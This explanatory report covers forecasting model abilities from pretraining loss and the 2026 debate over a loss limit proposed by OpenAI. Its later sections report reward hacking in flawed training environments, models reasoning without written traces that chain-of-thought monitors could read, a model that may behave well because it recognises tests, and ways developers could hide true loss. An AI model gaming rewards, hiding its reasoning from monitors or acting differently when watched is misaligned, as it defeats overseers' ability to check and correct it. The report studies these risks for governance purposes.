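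Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used it to predict how two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, would score on eight individual benchmarks. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the computation used for the two large models. On four of the benchmarks, the predictions for both models were within 2 points of the actual scores. Over all eight, the average error was about 4 points.

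The size of the error was fairly predictable. Score predictions tended to be worst on benchmarks where a small model's loss fluctuated most between copies saved near the end of its training (the correlation was 0.82). A developer can therefore identify the less trustworthy predictions before training the large model.

### Fifty correct tokens in a row

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it just by extrapolating the scores of small models. A simple calculation shows how this can happen while the loss falls smoothly.

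Suppose a task has one correct answer, 50 tokens long, and the model gives each correct token probability p when all the earlier ones are right. The chance of producing the whole answer is p⁵⁰. Since the loss on each token is −ln p, this equals e^(−50 × loss).

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token, in nats | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.223 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.5% |
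| 95% | 0.051 | 8% |
| 97% | 0.030 | 22% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 95% |

As the probability of each correct token rises from 95% to 99%, the loss on these tokens falls by only 0.04 nats, but success rises from 8% to 61%. From 80% to 90%, the loss falls by almost three times as much, but success reaches only 0.5%. On a test of 100 such questions, the models in the first two rows would both most likely score zero. The average loss on general text would hardly change either, because answers like these make up very little of it.

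In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. An exact-match score gives no credit for 49 correct tokens out of the 50. The share of correct tokens rises gradually in the table, and the logarithm of the success rate is −50 times the loss. Plotting either one makes the jump disappear. Gadre and colleagues point out that the formula for an exact sequence is a special case of their own, with ε and K equal to 1 and γ equal to the number of tokens.

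Smoother metrics can make forecasts possible. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from runs that used about a thousandth of the computation. But results on some individual problems did not improve steadily with scale.

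A model's usefulness can jump while its probabilities improve gradually, because users need it to succeed at the whole task. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. A user will probably give up on a model with 8% success, while one with 61% success is worth using, whatever metric a researcher prefers. This is consistent with the argument about metrics, but the gradual improvement helps a forecaster only if someone measured it in advance, on a task with known answers.

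Even the average loss on the answers doesn't determine the success rate. If every question has a loss of 0.031 nats per token, the model answers about 22% of them correctly. If half the questions have a loss of 0.051 and the other half 0.010, the average loss is the same, but the success rate is 34%. Researchers therefore have to fit the curve relating loss to score for each benchmark and cannot calculate it from the average loss.

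### Loss thresholds

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested copies saved during training on 12 benchmarks. At equal loss, models of different sizes had nearly the same scores. On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily as loss fell. The other four were MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), a similar Chinese collection, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and Chinese. On these, scores stayed at the guessing level until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb, and a smoother metric did not remove the jumps.

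Du and colleagues therefore propose defining an emergent ability as one that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss lack. This explains why a small model trained on a lot of text can have an ability that a larger, less thoroughly trained model lacks.

To test the argument about metrics, they scored the two exam benchmarks in two smoother ways, by the probability the model gave to the correct option and by the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and a target of 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Both measures still showed no improvement over guessing until the loss reached the same threshold.

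The format of the questions may explain part of this. Bhagia and colleagues note that small models fail when a prompt lists the options and they have to answer with a letter, an ability that appears only at several billion parameters. Researchers can measure progress at much smaller sizes by comparing the probabilities of the written-out answers instead, which is how a ladder of small models could predict MMLU scores so well. The threshold for the exams may therefore partly mark when a model learns to connect letters with answers, rather than when it acquires the knowledge.

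Format cannot explain the threshold on GSM8K, where the model writes out its reasoning and must get the final number right. The arithmetic of the 50 tokens does apply there, because one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. Du and colleagues tried the smoother metrics only on the exams, so their results do not rule out that the metric matters on the mathematics problems.

The loss threshold of 2.2 does not apply to other model families because, as the researchers acknowledge, it depends on the tokenizer and the training text. It also could not have been predicted from models with higher loss. The researchers trained 28 further models, with up to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion tokens of text, and all of them scored close to chance on the four benchmarks. Extrapolating from those scores would have predicted no improvement at lower loss.

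### Probability on the wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests pose another problem because the score depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the three other options get 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them gets 0.6. The loss on the correct answer is 0.92 nats in both cases.

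In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely results on individual questions followed training computation under different scoring methods, using five families of models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation on about 90% of questions. When they divided that probability by the total for all the listed options, only 40% of questions had such a strong correlation. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relation further.

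They found that larger models tend to assign more probability to the wrong options as well as the right one, but by amounts that vary greatly between questions. This is plausible, since a model that has learned what answers to science questions look like will assign more probability to all the listed options. They argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out over a benchmark, because a shift in probability between two wrong options changes the score only when one of them is close in probability to the right answer.

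The probability a model gives to wrong answers explains the erratic behaviour of single questions better than it explains whole benchmarks. Bhagia and colleagues predicted several multiple-choice scores well from the correct answers alone. When they used a task loss that also took the wrong answers into account, the prediction error for the 13-billion-parameter model rose from 0.7% to 20.2% of the true score on MMLU and from 2.5% to 10.5% on HellaSwag, but fell from 11.4% to 6.2% on ARC-Easy. Forecasts that use the wrong answers would probably have to model them question by question, which Schaeffer and colleagues leave to future work.

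### Equal loss with unequal ability

The two-step method assumes that equal loss means equal ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) supports this for models trained on the same mixture of text, even when their architectures are varied at random. For each task, the training data determine a curve relating score to loss, and a model's loss determines its position on that curve. The curves differ greatly between tasks, and on some tasks the score doesn't always improve as the loss falls.

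The most likely explanation for this regularity is that models trained on the same text learn roughly the same things in roughly the same order, as the theory of Michaud and colleagues would predict. Loss alone doesn't guarantee the regularity, because two models can have the same average loss and know different things, as the previous section showed.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found clear differences between models with the same loss and the same training text. They generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate its entropy and train models until the loss almost reached it. Their models filled in a missing token from the text on both sides. They measured what a model had learned by training a simple classifier to recover hidden grammatical categories from the model's internal activity.

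| Source of the classifier's input | Loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Model trained to do badly on later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| The true probabilities themselves | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The last row has a perfect loss, equal to the entropy of the text, and the worst accuracy on both tasks. On three kinds of generated text, larger models also scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Accuracy kept rising after the loss stopped falling. Liu and colleagues attribute this to flatness, which is how little the loss changes when the parameters shift slightly. Training tends to move towards flatter solutions, and the flatter models did better on the new tasks.

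These results do not really conflict with those of Du and colleagues. Two models at the entropy floor give the same probabilities in every context that occurs in the text, so prompting them with such text would not reveal any difference. Liu and colleagues found differences in the models' internal activity, which matter when somebody trains the models further. Du and colleagues only prompted their models, which were still well above the floor. Loss may therefore be a better guide to what a base model does when prompted than to what it can do after post-training.

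Equal loss is much weaker evidence of equal ability when models were trained on different text. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared the models that Gadre and colleagues trained on C4 with those trained on RedPajama. With loss measured on C4, the two groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. With loss measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to do much better on HellaSwag than RedPajama models with the same loss. C4 consists of filtered English web pages, so the models trained on it presumably saw little code and predict it badly, which has no bearing on their grasp of the everyday scenes in HellaSwag.

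On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code. A developer who used one of these losses to choose between training collections could therefore pick the wrong collection.

### How many tasks are predictable?

Lourie and colleagues also examined all 46 benchmarks that Gadre and colleagues had started with. On 18 of them (39%), the score closely followed a straight line after a suitable transformation of the loss. On each of the others, the score fell as the loss fell, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or rose abruptly.

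Much of the disagreement with the favourable results from 2024 comes from different choices of task and different standards of success. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average of 17 benchmarks on which even small models beat guessing, and reported that single benchmarks were hard to predict. Bhagia and colleagues left out two benchmarks because the results were too noisy. Their method fits an S-shaped curve, which allows for an abrupt rise in performance, whereas Lourie and colleagues count such a rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate.

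The 39% figure would probably be higher with larger models, more questions per benchmark and a more flexible curve, so it doesn't apply to language tasks in general. But the benchmarks and training datasets were standard, so the result is still a reason not to assume that a simple line fitted to small models will hold.

Studies sometimes disagree even on the same benchmark. As loss fell, CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in the models of Gadre and colleagues but improved smoothly in DataDecide, a collection of models that Magnusson and others released in 2025. The two projects used different prompts, architectures and numbers of answer options, so it is unclear which difference was responsible. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the models of Gadre and colleagues showed a trend, but the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses for one to appear. Lourie and colleagues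 conclude that researchers must check the relation between loss and performance in their own setting before they rely on it.

### Newer methods

One response to these problems is to leave out the loss. Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, predict the score directly from the computation C used in training:

−log(score) = A ÷ C^α

where A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark, and the researchers first rescale multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero. The formula has no constant like the one in a scaling law for loss, because a model could in principle answer every question correctly, however unpredictable ordinary text may be. (If some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, the ceiling is lower, and they give a version of the formula for that case.)

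They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the formula to the smaller runs. Its predictions for runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation were off by 2.0 points on average across 12 benchmarks, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K, the worst case. They report that their method works better than the two-step method, in which the errors of both steps compound.

Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted scores directly from model size and data, the average error was more than 30 points. But they extrapolated much further than Krajewski and colleagues, to OLMo models that used roughly 80 and 200 times as much computation as the largest model in the ladder. They also varied the ratio of training tokens to parameters widely, while Krajewski and colleagues kept it fixed in their main test. The direct method therefore seems good for short extrapolations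 within one training recipe, but there is no evidence yet that it works over a hundredfold increase in computation.

Another response is to use more of the information in the loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future scores from its scores so far and its probabilities on individual test tokens. The usual S-shaped curves assume that the average loss alone is enough to predict the score on every task, and the paper describes them as too rigid.

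*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the highest score that models with a given amount of pretraining computation can attain, rather than the typical score. One reason is that post-training can shift scores a great deal even when pretraining stays the same.

Nearly all the evidence that loss predicts task performance comes from short questions, many of them multiple-choice. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that researchers had not tested the earlier methods on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. These tasks require long chains of correct steps, so a small error in the predicted loss could cause a very large error in the predicted score.

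## What do the loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic show, and could a limit be set on them?

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their main models, which AI companies had rarely disclosed. Loss has fallen at both companies, and at OpenAI it fell much faster in 2026 than in earlier years. But some models with nearly equal losses differ greatly in ability because of what their developers did after pretraining. The limit on loss that Pachocki proposed when he released OpenAI's figures would therefore slow AI progress without stopping it. Outsiders would also have to check how each company measured its loss.

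### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki published the losses of 13 models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022. He acknowledged that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company keeps out of training. The table shows some of the losses, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

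| Model | Loss, nats per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Code is easier to predict than prose, so these perplexities are all low and the differences between them look small. The perplexities are easier to interpret when converted to e^(−loss), the typical probability a model assigned to the correct token. That probability rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model in late 2026.

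Most of the improvement came in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a newsletter post, notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. On this evidence, OpenAI's progress between those models came almost entirely from post-training.

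Raschka (2026) argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the recent fall in loss contradicts the view that pretraining had stopped producing better models. He would also like to see the losses plotted against training computation. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 reports that, in METR's analysis, this index did not accelerate as much as the improvement in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR later hypothesized that the gap may arise because models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer, which would affect benchmark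 scores but not loss.

### Could the acceleration be an artefact?

Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. One concern is that the test set contains only code. If recent models trained on a larger share of code, their loss could fall much faster on code than on other text.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against Ord's explanation. He measured the losses of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection. The three losses correlated strongly, and his conclusions were much the same whichever he used. This does not rule out Ord's explanation for OpenAI, which may have changed its training mixture more than the open-weight developers did.

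OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for it. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens with more information in each. Without a correction, the change would hide some of the improvement between the two models. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

OpenAI admits that the test set is small. Code is often repetitive, so some of the test code may resemble code in the training data. If a model had memorised 2% of the test tokens, and its loss on each was 0.8 nats lower as a result, its average loss would be 0.016 nats lower. A drop of that size takes almost nine months at the earlier rate of progress and about five weeks at the 2026 rate, so this much memorisation could distort the early part of the curve but could not produce the acceleration.

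### Abilities at particular losses

Pachocki links the models' losses to their abilities. Overfeed.news reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki as saying that he does not know what those abilities will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

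Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Without such predictions, it is hard to set a limit just above the loss at which models become dangerous. Du and colleagues' models gave no sign, while their loss was above 2.2, that they would soon start to solve school mathematics problems. OpenAI likewise connected 0.76 with mathematical discoveries only after a model had made them. Post-training was also improving over the same period, so a model with the same loss might not have made those discoveries two years earlier.

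### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's losses. The table lists the losses that 机器之心 reports for models with a score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The date for Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's 9 November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Model | Date | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
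| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
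| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but this does not mean that its models predict better, because each company uses its own code and units. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan therefore considers only the shapes of the curves comparable.

Anthropic's loss fell by 24%, from 0.313 to 0.237, between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Fable 5.2. OpenAI's fell by 16% between GPT-4, also released in March 2023, and GPT-6.2 Astra. Using percentages removes the difference in units, but the two losses are for different codebases with different entropy floors, so Anthropic has not necessarily removed a larger share of its reducible loss than OpenAI.

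Anthropic's curve also became steeper, but much less than OpenAI's. Its loss fell by about 0.018 a year between March 2023 and February 2025. Between April 2026, when the loss of Mythos Preview was 0.250, and November 2026, it fell at a rate of 0.022 a year for released models, or 0.043 if the unreleased November model is included. The higher rate is about two and a half times the early one, while METR found a sevenfold increase for OpenAI using released models only. Seven months is a short period for measuring a rate, but the figures suggest that OpenAI's acceleration was partly specific to the company.

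### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan objects that loss doesn't reflect progress from reinforcement learning, and his best evidence is OpenAI's curve. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index and o1 scores 142.5. o3 has almost the same loss and scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 is the more capable model.

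Loss still mattered among these models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without first writing out long reasoning, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores 10 points higher. But reinforcement learning added 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI also found that letting a model reason in writing does not reduce its perplexity. Loss therefore does not measure gains from longer reasoning, which can be very large in mathematics.

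Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. The three Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimal places, but their scores rise by 10.5 points. The unreleased model of August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score. Over longer periods, ability does rise as loss falls. The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.279 to 0.225 while their index score rose from 130 to 186.

Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. The lower bound is a rule of thumb, because a developer can waste a good base model with poor post-training, and a low average loss does not guarantee any particular skill. The missing upper bound matters more for setting a limit on loss, because regulators would want to know the most that a model with a given loss could do.

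The index is also unfair to OpenAI when used to compare the two companies. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in their public one. This has less effect on comparisons among OpenAI's own models.

### How fast do models improve at a fixed loss?

Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on loss would leave untouched. He collected 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the losses of their base models on text published after the training data of every model ended, and adjusted for their different tokenizers. He then fitted

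index = a + b × (loss of base model) + c × (release date)

where the index is the Epoch Capabilities Index and a, b and c come out of the fit. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. The constant c is the yearly improvement among models with the same loss.

| | Index points per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement at a fixed loss | 6.9 | 4.8 to 9.0 (95%) |
| Improvement of the best open-weight reasoning models | 13.3 | 11.6 to 14.9 (90%) |
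| Ratio | 52% | 35% to 75% (95%) |

If these rates held during a one-year freeze on loss, the best models would gain about 7 points instead of 13. Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if his result carries over to the leading closed models, which he considers far from certain. He adds that this slowdown might still be worthwhile, and might even be the right amount.

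The 6.9 points include everything that improved over time without lowering the base model's loss. Better post-training is one example, but longer reasoning and training material that resembles the benchmarks would have the same effect. The sample is also small. When Ivanov looked at only one laboratory's models, the ratio changed more, though 52% stayed within the margin of error.

Closed models have at times improved much faster at a fixed loss. The Sonnet models gained 10.5 points in eight months, or about 16 a year. OpenAI's models gained 22 points from GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, or about 24 a year. These scores come from Anthropic's version of the index, so the comparison with Ivanov's figures is rough. The companies were introducing large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning at the time, and they may not be able to repeat so large a gain.

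Ivanov's "at most" is not a strict bound, because a limit would change what developers do. A company that could no longer lower its loss would put more money and researchers into post-training, and progress at a fixed loss might then exceed 6.9 points a year. But reinforcement learning may need ever better base models to keep producing gains. If it does, progress would slow by more than half as the old base models reached their limits. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also consider this dependence unclear.

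### The case for a common limit

Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and on a condition they must meet before anyone crosses it. After meeting that condition, they would set another limit and condition. The passage that Davidmanheim quotes gives the example of developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects such monitoring, and other current ways of checking models, to get less reliable as loss falls.

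Loss has some advantages for this purpose. As 机器之心 summarises the argument, loss reflects a wide range of abilities in one number and saturates more slowly than most benchmarks. It can also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which is useful if that stage carries risks of its own.

Loss is also a better basis for a limit than training computation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to decide which models they cover. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some of the most capable, with fewer operations than that. Better methods let a developer build a stronger model with the same computation. A limit on loss would account for those methods to the extent that they improve prediction, because better prediction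 lowers the loss.

Larsen and colleagues of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, list four weaknesses that Pachocki himself names: losses are hard to compare between companies, they do not correspond to evaluations that anyone can act on, they do not reflect progress outside pretraining, and their floor is unknown. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily solve the first problem by preparing a shared test set. They think the unknown floor and the lack of a link to evaluations only make it harder to decide when to impose a limit. They believe one should be imposed now because security, alignment and society's readiness are all inadequate.

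Developers' losses could probably be compared if they all reported bits per byte on the same new text. A limit on loss would also reverse the usual incentive to train on test data, because a company whose model memorised the shared test would get a lower loss and reach the limit sooner.

A limit can also be set without knowing the floor. A loss of 0.70 on a given text is a definite result whatever the text's entropy, although a limit below the entropy would never take effect. But without that knowledge, nobody can say what share of the remaining reducible loss a proposed limit would leave.

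The companies would also have to decide how low each one's loss may go. If every company froze its loss at its present level, those behind would have to stay behind. A single limit on a shared test would let them catch up, so capabilities could keep spreading even if the best models did not improve.

The proposal drew support from outside OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and to build limits around, according to the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, which urges all leading companies to publish their losses. The newsletter argues that the figures need not be comparable at first, because how loss changes within one family of models is already informative. When critics raised the tokenizer problem, OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for it would not be hard, Davidmanheim reports.

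### Making the loss look worse

A limit on loss would give developers a reason to make their models look worse than they are, the opposite of their usual incentive on benchmarks.

A model could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity. The simplest example is a model that never writes the letter Z, which Ivanov uses, as do Larsen and colleagues. The model gives zero probability to any token containing Z, so its perplexity is infinite if such a token occurs in the test.

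A less obvious version needs only a small change to the logits. Suppose a few rare tokens make up one in a thousand tokens in the test, and the developer subtracts 100 from their logits. The loss on each of them rises by nearly 100 nats, so the average rises by nearly 0.1. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would have a measured loss of about 0.78 and appear worse than GPT-6.2 Astra. The developer could instantly undo the change by adding 100 back. An auditor who looked at the losses on individual tokens would notice the change immediately, because the loss on these tokens would be extremely high.

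Kaplan is more concerned about changes that look like ordinary engineering, and 机器之心 lists several of his examples. Developers usually shrink the training steps near the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. They could shrink the steps less without making the final product worse after reinforcement learning. They could also add other goals to the training objective, or let the format of the test drift away from that of the training data. A company might have honest reasons for any of these choices. Customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by making it worse. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to make the product worse or lie, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie.

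Some models do not have a loss in the usual sense. A text diffusion model, for example, fills in many tokens over several passes instead of predicting them one at a time from left to right. Larsen and colleagues mention similar problems with models that predict several tokens at once or fill in missing tokens. It may be unclear whether a company adopted such a design to evade the limit or because it works better.

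Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model briefly to bring out abilities the company has hidden. With such audits, the limit could apply to the lowest loss an auditor can reach with a fixed amount of further training, which would be better than relying on the loss the company reports. A company would then gain nothing from the letter Z or the altered logits. The rule would work less well if a developer had made its base model worse in a way that only expensive reinforcement learning would repair.

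Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, called perplexity easy to manipulate because a developer could surely raise it while barely reducing the model's useful abilities. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures are easier to manipulate, though he agreed that sabotaging performance on a known test would be simple. Both could be right. Honest developers have little reason to distort loss while it is only a research tool, but a binding limit would give them one, so loss would need outside checks that it has not needed before.

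OpenAI's proposal does not include those checks. The Rupture Brief points out that each company would score itself on its own private code, and that a related essay by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman names no outside verifier. Kaplan wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies with access similar to employees', and 机器之心 reports that both companies have committed to this.

### Would a limit push developers towards something worse?

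Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would make development more dangerous, because companies would use smaller base models and put them through much more reinforcement learning. They could also move some next-token prediction into the later stage, where the limit would not apply.

He is concerned that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, including behaviour that its designers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, each with its own tasks and rewards. If the rewards in one of them are flawed, a model may learn to seek a high score instead of doing the task properly. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

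Kaplan supports the argument with automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together. 机器之心 gives their scores for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what people intended. A lower score is better.

| Model, from smallest to largest base model | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

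The models with stronger base models behaved better. However, Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could account for some of its good behaviour. The audits also lack the most important comparison, between models with the same base model and different amounts of reinforcement learning, because a limit on loss would hold the base model fixed while reinforcement learning increased. The four audited models had different base models and roughly the same post-training, so they cannot show how much worse behaviour would be under such a limit.

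There is also evidence that lower loss can make models harder to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results which indicate that models with a lower base-model loss can do more without writing out their reasoning. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning cannot catch a plan that the model never writes down. Kaplan concedes that OpenAI found this relation and reported somewhat less readable reasoning from GPT-6 Astra, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models. He replies that better pretraining also produces better monitors, and he considers unrestrained reinforcement learning the greater risk.

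The evidence is too thin to settle which risk is greater. But a limit on loss is better suited to the monitoring problem than to AI capability in general. If falling loss lets models reason without writing it down, it makes sense to hold loss steady until there is a replacement for chain-of-thought monitors, even if other abilities keep improving. This would not be a complete solution. As draganover notes, changes to a model's architecture can also increase what it does without written reasoning.

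### Research that continues under a limit

A limit on the models companies train does not stop them from looking for better training methods. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic raised this problem. Companies could test new methods on small models and hold those methods back until the limit ended.

At OpenAI's 2026 rate, a year of saved-up progress would lower loss by about 0.16 nats, slightly more than the whole difference between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The real gain would probably be smaller, because researchers couldn't test their ideas on the largest models. But a company could use much of it within a few months of the limit ending, and so could anyone who broke the agreement or stole the methods. For this reason, Stein-Perlman thinks limits should not target the capabilities of new models at all. He would rather cap computation or, failing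 that, require a delay before companies deploy new models.

Larsen and colleagues answer that almost every way of slowing AI has a similar effect. Companies that must move computing power away from research can move it back later, and those that must delay deployment will have stronger models waiting. This saved-up progress makes a limit harmful overall only if the later acceleration does more harm than the extra time does good. Developers might also lift the limit gradually, or never lift it. Larsen and colleagues would still much prefer to add restrictions on research into better pretraining methods.

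A limit would also be hard to end safely. Stein-Perlman points out that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and he doubts that anyone will find a way soon. If the condition for resuming were "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors", people could disagree about whether a new monitor is good enough, and the companies under the limit would want it to qualify.

### What would a limit on loss hold back?

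A limit on loss would mainly restrain new base models. They could not become much better at predicting text overall, whether through larger training runs or better methods, and this would probably slow gains in general knowledge and in reasoning that models do not write down. Models could still learn more rare but dangerous knowledge, because it has almost no effect on the average loss.

Finished models would still improve through reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software tools, and companies could use them to speed up their own research. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into an AI researcher better than any human. Such a system could help build stronger ones despite the limit.

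They still support the proposal as it stands, provided that a reasonable third party decides whether companies comply. They expect auditors to notice the worst evasions, and even a flawed first agreement could give companies a standard to amend. The limit misses post-training, which they see as a reason to add other limits. They accept that companies might treat this limit as sufficient and stop working on the others, which would be a reason to reject it, but they think having any standard at all matters more than that risk.

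Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: the general ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. These cover much of what loss leaves out. A company can calculate a capability index only after post-training, when the model already exists, whereas loss is available earlier. The measures could also support a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies wait a set number of days after training a new leading model before using it for AI research. Unlike a limit on loss, this wait would address the use of models to build better models.

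Both companies have already shown they will accept some delay. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, which Altman and Brockman said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. According to 机器之心, Anthropic announced in late November that it would postpone pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks. Each company decided alone, and neither pause depended on a measured loss.

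## How does an unknown floor affect forecasts of AI capability?

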